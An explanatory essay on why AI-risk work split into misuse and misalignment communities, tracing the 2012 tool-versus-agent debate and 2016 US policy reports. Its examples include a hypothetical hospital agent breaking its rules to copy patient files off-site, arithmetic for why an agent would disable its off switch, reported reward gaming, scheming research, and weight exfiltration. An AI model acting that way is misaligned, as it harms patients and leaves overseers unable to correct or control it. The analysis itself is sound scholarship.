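# Misuse and Misalignment: Why Work on AI Risk Split into Two Communities

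## What misuse and misalignment mean, and who works on each

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by whether anyone intended the harm. *Misuse* is harm that someone intentionally causes using an AI system. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. Officials, defence and cyber specialists, and arms-control experts worked mostly on misuse, while a smaller network of researchers, many of them at AI companies, worked mostly on misalignment. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called a similar division, between misuse and accidents, "a prevailing approach in the field".

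### One leak, three explanations

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to handle its billing records. One night the agent copies 40,000 patient files to a storage account outside the hospital, and an administrator finds out the next morning.

Perhaps a criminal bought a clerk's password, logged in as the clerk and told the agent to make the copies so he could sell them. This is misuse, because the agent did as it was told and the criminal is the culprit. The hospital calls the police and a cybersecurity firm. The fixes aim to keep such people from getting what they want out of the agent: stronger logins, limits on what a clerk's account may request, alarms for odd requests, and prosecution.

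It may also be that no criminal was involved. The billing manager had asked the agent to finish the monthly accounts by morning, the server ran short of space, and the agent moved the work to an outside account although its instructions ruled that out. Everybody who gave it an instruction meant well, and a new password would not fix the problem. This is misalignment, where the problem lies in the agent's behaviour and the training that produced it. The hospital needs somebody who understands machine learning, the method by which such systems learn from data, to work out why the agent put finishing the job ahead of the rule. The remedy is different training and closer oversight.

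A third investigator might accept the second account but look for an earlier cause. The hospital had deployed the agent without testing it because rival hospitals were already saving money with theirs and the board was afraid of falling behind. This is *structural risk*, harm that arises from incentives and competition among actors even if nobody misuses AI and no system malfunctions. Economists, lawyers and regulators are the people to ask about it. A new board would face the same pressure, so the likely remedy is a testing rule that binds all the hospitals.

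Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw the same distinction by what people would change to reduce the risk. People who think about misuse want to change a malicious person's motives or access, and they look to experts in fields such as biotechnology. Those who think about accidents want engineers to be more careful or competent, so they look to machine-learning scientists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue for a structural view, which assumes that changing any single actor would often do little to reduce the risk. People who take this view look to social scientists and historians.

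*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, groups AI risks by the kind of remedy they need. Its four areas are misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is the adversary; mistakes, which come from the complexity of the world; and structural risks, which come from incentives and culture. Against misuse, the paper proposes training models to refuse harmful requests, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users, monitoring, and guarding the model against theft. Against misalignment, it proposes better oversight and training first. In case these fail, it adds a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider and limits and monitors what it can access.

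Monitoring and access control appear on both lists. A hospital that blocked transfers to unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the leak without knowing whether misuse or misalignment caused it. The distinction matters more afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to look for an intruder or take the agent out of service. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

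### Where the definitions are firm and where they are not

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that "harmful" is a political word. Their examples include the Chinese government's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, which that government would be unlikely to call misuse.

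Misuse is hard to prevent because AI is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. Software that searches for new medicines can also find new poisons, and a model that finds security holes helps both the people who patch them and the people who use them to break in. Any restriction therefore also prevents some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

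Misalignment has a wide sense and a narrow one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than a hundred experts, many of them nominated by governments and international bodies, uses the wide sense. It defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities against "human intentions, values, or norms", and adds that whose intentions count depends on the context. Shah and colleagues use the word only where the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly. By their definition, an agent that copied the files because it mistook the outside account for the hospital's own backup made a mistake, while one that knew the rule and copied them anyway was misaligned. The two leaks look the same in the server's logs, so telling them apart takes evidence about how the agent arrived at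 the action, and that evidence is often poor.

*Accident risk*, harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, is the older and broader label, and writers often included misalignment in it. It also covers failures such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Some alignment researchers dislike the term. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one reader took the post's author to mean that a disaster caused by negligence is not an accident. Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, thought the word left room for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The disagreement is partly about wording, but negligence is also hard to classify. A company that knowingly releases a barely tested system intends no harm, yet calling the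 result an accident can sound too forgiving.

*Loss of control* is the extreme case of misalignment, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

A *tool AI* computes and reports answers and leaves action to people, while an *agent* chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. If the hospital had bought a tool, the software would have warned that the server was nearly full, and a clerk would have decided where the files went. The criminal could still have used a tool to find out which records were worth stealing, but the second story needs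 an agent. Tools can still be misaligned, since a system that only answers questions can mislead the people who act on its answers. But someone who pictures AI as a tool will find misuse easier to imagine than misalignment.

A *threat model* is an explicit statement of who or what might cause harm, with what abilities and by what route. For the first leak, the threat is roughly a thief with one stolen password who can type instructions to the agent but cannot alter it, and who wants files he can sell. For the second, the threat is the agent itself, which has whatever permissions the hospital gave it and could cause harm through any shortcut that gets the accounts done. A hospital that wrote down only the first threat model would have had no reason to limit the agent when an honest manager was giving the orders.

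### Safety and security as engineers use the words

Engineers made a similar distinction long before AI, between *safety*, which concerns unintended failure, and *security*, which concerns deliberate attack. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message. Alice sends Bob some text over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob computes the number again from the text he received, and if the results differ, noise has damaged the message. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, an attacker who can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice and Bob need to include a secret key in the calculation, so that nobody without the key can produce the right number.

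The mathematics differs in the same way. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety work can usually treat failure as a matter of probability. If *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the damage a system with settings *θ* does in situation *x*, the safety engineer picks *θ* to make the average of *L* small over the situations the system is likely to meet. The security engineer has to assume that an opponent picks *x*, and so chooses *θ* to minimize the largest *L* the opponent can cause. If a certain odd phrase makes the hospital's agent leak a file, and ordinary staff type it once in a million requests, the average damage is tiny, but a thief who learns the phrase will type it every time.

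Safety and security developed separate institutions. Qi and colleagues recount that in aviation, safety means equipment standards and operating procedures, while security means passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, and each draws on its own experts. The United States found nuclear safety technology easier to share with other countries than nuclear security methods, because sharing those methods could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both ideas, which made negotiations harder. Safety rules for medical devices did not ensure that manufacturers considered hackers, so the US Food and Drug Administration issued separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014. Funding for AI research was divided in the same way. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's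 research agency, DARPA, funded that kind of work under another programme.

Misalignment is roughly a safety problem and misuse a security problem, though neither match is exact. Misalignment fits with safety because it involves no outside attacker. But if a misaligned agent looks for ways around its restrictions, average failure rates are no longer a good guide, and the worst-case thinking used in security fits better. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security to contain such an agent.

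Misuse fails to fit for another reason. Qi and colleagues define security as protecting the system from the world, and safety as protecting the world from the system. A fraudster who asks an unrestricted model to write a thousand convincing emails can take victims' money without breaching the model's security. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define the safety of an AI system to cover both malicious misuse and malfunction, and keep "security" for resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of code. So an official and an alignment researcher can both say they work on "AI safety" and mean quite different jobs.

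### Two communities, and a third

The *alignment community* consists of the researchers, forums, funders and laboratory teams whose main concern is misalignment. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Its members now work largely at AI companies and at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests advanced models. Many enter through programmes such as MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors and saw applications rise about twentyfold in three years. They post papers online before peer review, or write on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advice, forecasting and prize competitions among the other things that hold the community together. The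 money comes mainly from philanthropists, above all Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The next largest donor in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy, gave an estimated $60 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article is critical of the community.

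The *security and policy community* consists of the officials, defence and cyber specialists, arms-control experts and think tanks whose main concern is who gets AI and what they do with it. It is the older and more diffuse of the two communities, and no single forum or donor defines it. Its members work in ministries, defence agencies and institutes such as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. They tend to come from political science, law, the military or cybersecurity; Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science when he and Dafoe published their essay, on the national-security site Lawfare. Governments fund much of the work, and foundations fund some of the rest. Members typically write reports that end with recommendations to policymakers, and they typically propose the remedies Anderljung and Hazell discuss, such as customer checks and export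 controls on chips. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a recent example, says that policymakers, its audience, are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment. The homeland-security outlet HSToday likewise found that discussions of risk give less prominence to questions of control than to threats from "nefarious actors".

These descriptions fit typical members, but many people and funders don't match them. Dafoe, who helped write the Lawfare essay, also co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Coefficient Giving funds both alignment and biosecurity, a classic misuse concern. The alignment non-profit FAR.AI lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank from the security side, among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

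A third group, usually called AI ethics, belongs to neither community and studies fairness and the harm AI systems already do. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces it to older research on the social effects of algorithms, which gained momentum as deployed systems began to cause visible harm, and names FAccT and AIES as the field's main conferences. At the hospital, its members might have asked long before the leak whether the software billed poorer patients wrongly more often than others. The divide between safety and ethics is separate from the one between misuse and misalignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that people in AI safety often treat work on bias and privacy as marginal to their field, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or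 ethics.

There are three possible explanations for why the people who worry about misuse and the people who worry about misalignment formed separate communities. They may have seen AI differently, one side as a tool that people use and the other as an agent with its own aims. If so, their early writings should disagree about what the machines would be like. Their institutions may have differed instead, since a defence ministry deals with adversaries and a machine-learning laboratory deals with systems that fail to behave as intended. In that case, people with much the same picture of AI should have worked on different problems depending on who employed them. Or they may have chosen to divide the work, in which case each side should have acknowledged the other problem in its agenda-setting documents and left it to others.

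## The 2012 dispute over whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and originally aimed to build advanced AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that such a system would probably be dangerous, and the Institute began working on how to make it safe. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the subject at Oxford until it closed in 2024. LessWrong opened in 2009 to host Yudkowsky's essays and debate about them. One participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* thinks the essays caught on in Silicon Valley because engineers recognized the scientific language, whereas older talk of immortality and superintelligence had reminded them of religion. Newspapers began covering the argument after Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*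 in 2014.

### Why the argument needs an agent but no villain

The argument rests on two claims. The first, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can be very good at getting results and still have almost any goal, including one its makers would hate. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so any goal the makers specify will probably leave something out. The second, instrumental convergence, is that a few things help with almost any goal, including money, computing power and staying switched on.

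Simple arithmetic illustrates the second claim. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 probability of finishing its task if it keeps running, but there is a one in five chance that somebody will switch it off before it can finish. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, the chance is 0.9. The calculation doesn't depend on what the task is, so the result is the same for curing a disease and for sorting invoices. An agent that also had the goal of obeying its operators might leave the switch alone, but somebody would have to build that goal into it correctly.

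This story can happen even if everyone in it is kind and careful, but it does need an agent, because a program that prints the numbers 0.72 and 0.9 and then stops poses no threat to the switch.

### Karnofsky's Google Maps

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the part about tools. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to him. If he dislikes the route, he changes a setting and asks again. He thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be set up to do so. Even Watson, the IBM system that played on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers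 with a score for each.

He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, to arrive as a tool. He thought a tool would be much safer than an agent and still extremely useful. It might even work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's research redundant. It bothered him that the Institute had published almost nothing on this possibility. One paper that people often recommended to him defined artificial intelligence from the start as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world.

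Karnofsky had tried the idea out a year earlier on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the Institute's work. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published their call and the emails that followed, in which Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program. Simplified and with the names changed, it runs like this:

```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
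    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rate(outcome, goal)
    keep the action if its score is the highest so far
report(best_action)
```

A tool looks for the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *D* is the data, *f* predicts the outcome and *U* scores it. An agent can do the same calculation, and differs only in that it executes the action instead of reporting it.

That word changes what every earlier line means in practice. Suppose the hospital's billing manager asks the program to finish the accounts by morning on a server that is low on disk space.

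| Line | The program reports | The program executes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | If it misunderstands, the manager sees an odd suggestion and rephrases. | If it misunderstands, it acts on the misunderstanding. |
| Go through possible actions | "Copy the files to an outside account" is an item on a list. | Copying the files is something it can do, and so perhaps is changing its own permissions. |
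| Predict the outcome | The data are fixed, and the forecast covers what happens if staff take the advice. | Its actions change the situation, so it needs new data, and a good forecast includes staff trying to stop it. |
| Rate the outcome | Privacy counts for nothing if the goal omits it, but the manager may notice. | Privacy still counts for nothing, and nobody looks before the files move. |
| Last line | A person decides. | The highest score decides. |

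Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that kept calling the predictor and carried out whichever action scored best. His example was a small program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

He did not think this helped the Institute much, because he feared a human using the tool to seize control of the world more than he feared the machine. He wrote that such a program would be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. A greedy owner would have no interest in research on how to make AI friendly. When others told him that people would race to build agents to gain power, he answered that the remedy was security measures to stop them.

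So two people with similar backgrounds in this debate, neither from a defence ministry or an AI laboratory, reached different remedies largely because they imagined different kinds of AI. This is some evidence that the split began with how people saw AI. But Tallinn agreed that the tool would be unsafe in the wrong hands. He put that danger in the same category as nanotechnology or biotechnology getting out of control, then returned to the AGI problem. That looks more like a choice to divide the work than a disagreement about what AI would be. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, was on the original call and doubted both pictures. Tallinn had compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei suspected that the whole framework might be wrong.

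Most AI agents in use in 2026 have the structure Tallinn described. A language model produces text, a surrounding program runs some of that text as commands, and the results go back to the model, which produces the next step. The program is short enough for hobbyists to write their own. Karnofsky was right that tools would come first, since chatbots that mainly answered questions reached a mass public before agents were very useful. He was also right that developers could leave out the "execute" step. He was less accurate about how the tool would work internally. He expected a list of actions and scores that people could inspect, but a language model contains no such list. If a user asks it for its reasons, it produces more text, which may not match how it reached the answer.

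### Yudkowsky on the difficulty of "report"

Yudkowsky replied on LessWrong that summer. He spent much of the reply arguing that Karnofsky's program looked safe because innocent-sounding English words hid its hard parts.

One difficulty with the phrase "possible actions" is that there are usually far too many to check. Google Maps does not check every route but uses shortcuts to decide which ones to consider, and a general planner would need much cleverer shortcuts. Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube as an example. Computer scientists needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool that beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own software, and its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

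The "report" step, in which the tool explains its recommendation, was harder still. A chess program's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a doctor may have no way to check. Someone must then tell the program what makes a good explanation, and that instruction can go wrong like any other goal. One LessWrong reader imagined a patient asking a tool for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, so the forecast proves accurate and the disease is gone at no cost, though the tool has only printed a sentence.

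Yudkowsky also denied that most software only gives advice. Cars apply stability control without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent, a point he thought Tallinn had conceded too easily.

He was right about the explanations. By 2026 models routinely produce more code and analysis than their users can read, and a user who approves a plan without understanding it provides little protection. His claim that the same experts would be needed is harder to assess, because the Institute had prepared for systems whose goals and decision rules would be written in mathematics, while companies trained networks on enormous amounts of text and then tried to find out what the networks had learned. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17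 AI safety experts, and nine of them thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical arguments of the kind Yudkowsky and Bostrom made. One of the 17, Jamie Bernardi, pointed out that if a modern system does seek power, it may have learned to do so from human writing.

### Gwern on why tools become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a good tool AI would soon become an agent, because people want an AI that takes them to their destination rather than one that only gives them directions.

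His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a program needs 30 minutes for a job and a person needs another 30 to check it. Dropping the check makes the process twice as fast. If a better program does its part in three minutes, the job takes 33 minutes with the check and three without, so dropping the check makes it eleven times as fast. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gets a larger speedup from removing the person.

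The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the humans mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

His other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to run an experiment should learn more than one that can't. He also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose only to answer. The proof assumes the agent has learned when that is the best choice, and whether agents will learn this is a large part of what worries people about them. Google Maps is also a weaker example of a tool than Karnofsky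 supposed. Thousands of drivers follow its advice, which changes the traffic, and residents of Los Angeles have complained about this for years.

The economic argument has held up best. AI companies compete to sell agents that work for long stretches without interruption. Many of these agents let the user approve each command, but people who trust a system check it less, as Gwern expected. He allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents, and in some fields they have. The argument about intelligence looks at least half right. Developers now train leading models partly by trial and reward on tasks that involve acting, and searching the web and running code often improve a model's answers to ordinary questions. Still, Gwern notes that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could convincingly play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text.

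Karnofsky had imagined that whoever released an agent for gain would be a reckless programmer ignoring common sense, and he wanted security measures to stop such people. Instead, well-known companies released agents openly, because customers wanted them and competitors were selling them. Security measures designed to stop reckless individuals do little about this commercial pressure, which is closer to structural risk. The Institute's mathematics was not designed for it either.

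### How the community kept itself going

The people who held these views in 2012 had few jobs to offer and little standing in universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how they still built a lasting field. Ahmed presented the work in progress at CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. The study describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and decides to spend her career on AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. Eventually she notices that one community has shaped most of her big decisions.

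Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prizes reinforce one another. Members use forecasts to judge how much time is left, and a short forecast makes a career change look urgent. Short forecasts also affect how people publish. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to sit around writing papers. Forums suit people in such a hurry, and newcomers learn from them which problems the community considers important. Prizes then draw more people to those problems.

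Money sped this up, including a large round of grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed with his exchange the same year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025, and attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training. As a career-advice organization, 80,000 Hours has an interest in saying so, but its account agrees with that of Ahmed and colleagues, who are much more critical. Neither account shows whether the community's ideas are correct, since a field that recruits through student societies can still be right.

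### Was the insularity a choice?

Critics say the same practices cut the field off from people who might have corrected it. Eight of the 17 experts McLean interviewed called AI safety too insular. Gillian Hadfield complained that the field's researchers treat "human values" as a fixed list because they don't consult social scientists. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that some members wanted to keep out people who thought differently.

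Transformer reports a more specific worry about research on scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its overseers. A group of scientists compared this work with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language in apes were too quick to see it. They noted that the papers on scheming come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that powerful AI was near. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* added that the community had warned of the danger before it built a broad coalition to act on it.

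The usual defence is that outsiders weren't interested. A commenter under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a LessWrong discussion of McLean's interviews, described the field's habits as "a trauma response" to two decades of neglect by the scientific establishment. David Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, supports this for the early years. Krueger, now a machine-learning professor, went to the University of Montreal in 2013 hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, and found that they had hardly thought about it. After *Superintelligence* came out, he argued about the risk with his supervisor Yoshua Bengio and others in a 66-reply email thread. Bengio blamed the fears on too much science fiction, and another time objected that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent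 scientists warning about the risk. Krueger told Canada's Parliament that for most of his career the subject was taboo and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

This defence is weaker for later years. Krueger dates the change to around 2020, when alignment methods proved useful for getting language models to do what people asked, and other researchers then began coming to him with questions. Yet in 2023, when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers.

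In a related defence, Evan Hubinger told McLean that theory was the best anyone could do before capable general models existed to experiment on. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, pointing out that researchers could have attacked Go-playing programs, as they later did, soon after a strong public program appeared in 2017.

US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer. It is hard to know how much more officials would have done if the community had pressed them, because for years most of its members considered policy a dead end. Bernardi attributed this to a general mistrust of government. The commenter who wrote of trauma thought the early members were so bad at politics that sticking to technical work may have been wise. The community had few contacts with people who worked on weapons, crime and espionage, who in turn had little reason to read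 LessWrong.

### What the agent picture revealed and what it hid

By thinking about agents, this group identified some problems well before anyone could observe them in a capable system. One was reward gaming, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In 2012, Yudkowsky used the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. He concluded from the equations that such an agent would seize control of its own reward button. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the problem to mainstream machine learning in 2016. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the evaluator METR judged that they did so mainly to learn how a test was scored.

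Resistance to correction was another problem, and someone who thought of AI only as a better Google Maps would have had no reason to work on it. In his emails to Bengio's group, Krueger quoted a research agenda in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, warned that a system choosing the best way to complete a task would tend to avoid being switched off or repurposed. The agenda used the word "corrigible" for systems without this tendency. It cited a paper that described an attempt to design a workable off switch for an intelligent agent and reported that the problem was still wide open.

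The same picture mostly left out human adversaries. Tallinn asked whether rival groups with powerful AI would try to sabotage each other's systems. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but said it didn't seem very relevant and moved on, although a defence ministry would plan for exactly this kind of sabotage. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all", a passage that *Diary of a Doomer* quotes. They saw both problems, but treating misuse as a short-term problem made it easy for people worried about extinction to leave it to others.

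Some still resist giving misuse more attention. Another commenter under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* complained that advocates talk to officials about AI-made bioweapons to sound normal, even when they consider an AI takeover the greater danger.

Ordinary computer security was neglected in the same way. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop tripwires, hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to misbehave, but a thief who copied the program could have run it without them.

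## How US government reports treated AI as a tool, 2016 to 2021

Officials who had handled earlier dangerous technologies routinely dealt with thieves, smugglers and hostile governments. Their methods differ, but all start with who holds a capability. Arms-control negotiators count what each side has and look for ways to verify the count. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, and inspectors from each country visited the other's bases. Non-proliferation officials try to keep the number of holders small. Cyber defenders look for intruders, work out who sent them and lock them out.

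Export licensing works the same way. An American firm that wants to sell a controlled item abroad applies to the Commerce Department, where an official asks what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The official doesn't ask what the item might do by itself, because the question is unnecessary for something like a missile part. Suppose the official applied the same questions to the hospital's billing agent. It is ordinary office software, it stays in the country, its owner is reputable and its purpose is harmless. The official would approve it, and the agent would still copy the 40,000 files.

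### The White House report of October 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written comments. These led to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Most of the report's 23 recommendations concern research, training, regulation and the government's own use of AI.

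The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, or AGI, was at least decades away. The covering letter called the arrival of AGI within 20 years "very unlikely". The council's own footnotes show that the evidence for this confidence was thin. Expert guesses ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and in one survey half the AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin toss.

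The report argued that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the worries were justified. It said the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on the longer term.

Reviewers disagreed about this. Bundy (2017), in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, praised the council for "wisely" ignoring the idea that machines might overtake people. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, mocked the report's comparison of AI with mobile computing and suggested comparing it with the origin of life instead. He wanted the public to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. Although he took superintelligence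 seriously, he proposed preventing secret systems with the methods of arms control. The government would detect and analyse powerful AI the way it detects nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

"Ignoring" was also a little unfair to the council, whose members knew that a machine could go wrong without anyone misusing it. They reprinted a list of problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so it won't find any mess. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, had spoken at one of the workshops. In response, the council recommended a "mature field of AI safety engineering", modelled on the engineering of aircraft, bridges and power plants.

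### Were the right policies the same either way?

An official who would choose the same policy under either forecast can stop arguing about the forecast. In 2016 this reasoning had unexpected support from the people who were most worried. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects what several of them had asked for. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, advised against broad regulation. He wanted more technical research, and incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed four research topics that it called "shovel ready":

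- how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is rare;
- how to make sure it does not resist being halted;
- how to stop it from gaming its rewards;
- how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational.

None of this conflicts with the council's advice, and MIRI called the outcome "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

The weakness in the argument is timing. The council reported that major advances in computer science have taken 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to industrial maturity. At that pace, a method for controlling advanced AI that researchers began developing in 2016 would be ready in 2031 at the earliest, a year after the early end of the expert range. An official who took the early date seriously would have funded a great deal of such research at once, while one who expected general AI in a century could have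 funded just a few doctoral students. None of the 23 recommendations set aside money for research on controlling advanced systems. A companion research plan listed long-term safety and "value alignment" as topics, but without a budget.

The two forecasts also require different amounts of information. The council wanted early warning of general AI and described three kinds of milestone that researchers had suggested. The first was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person. The second was a single method that could do tasks that had previously required several methods. The third was transfer learning, where a model trained to translate English into Spanish could use what it had learned to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Language models reached the second and third milestones long before any robot could clean a house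 as well as a person.

The council relied on companies to keep the government informed about such milestones, although it recognized that competition might make them secretive. Voluntary reports are enough if general AI is a distant curiosity, but the government needs the right to inspect companies' work if general AI might be dangerous and close.

The policies also differ on how fast to adopt AI. Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told a workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of" it. The council wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. But it gave no agency the job of checking this outside regulated products such as cars and aircraft.

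So the council was roughly right about the first steps, but it should not have treated them as sufficient. It also planned nothing further in case AI advanced faster than it had forecast.

### Who asked for what

The comments sent to the White House don't divide neatly into two communities. The US Chamber of Commerce treated AI purely as a tool. Its representative, Tim Day, wrote that "AI operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI assume machines will become conscious. He thought the risk to watch was that people might use AI harmfully, by error or malice. Castro and New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, likewise urged officials not to give in to "alarmist narratives". Soares's submission contains a direct reply to the Chamber's point about consciousness. Researchers worried that a system might pursue its programmed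 goals "all too well", which doesn't require consciousness.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, took a position in between. It told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. But it also requested funding for AI safety engineering and warned that autonomous systems can make decisions too quickly and in too great a number for people to monitor. It suggested that the government consider limiting their speed and scale in some settings, which went further than anything Soares requested. AAAI could take the danger seriously without believing in superintelligence because it thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine.

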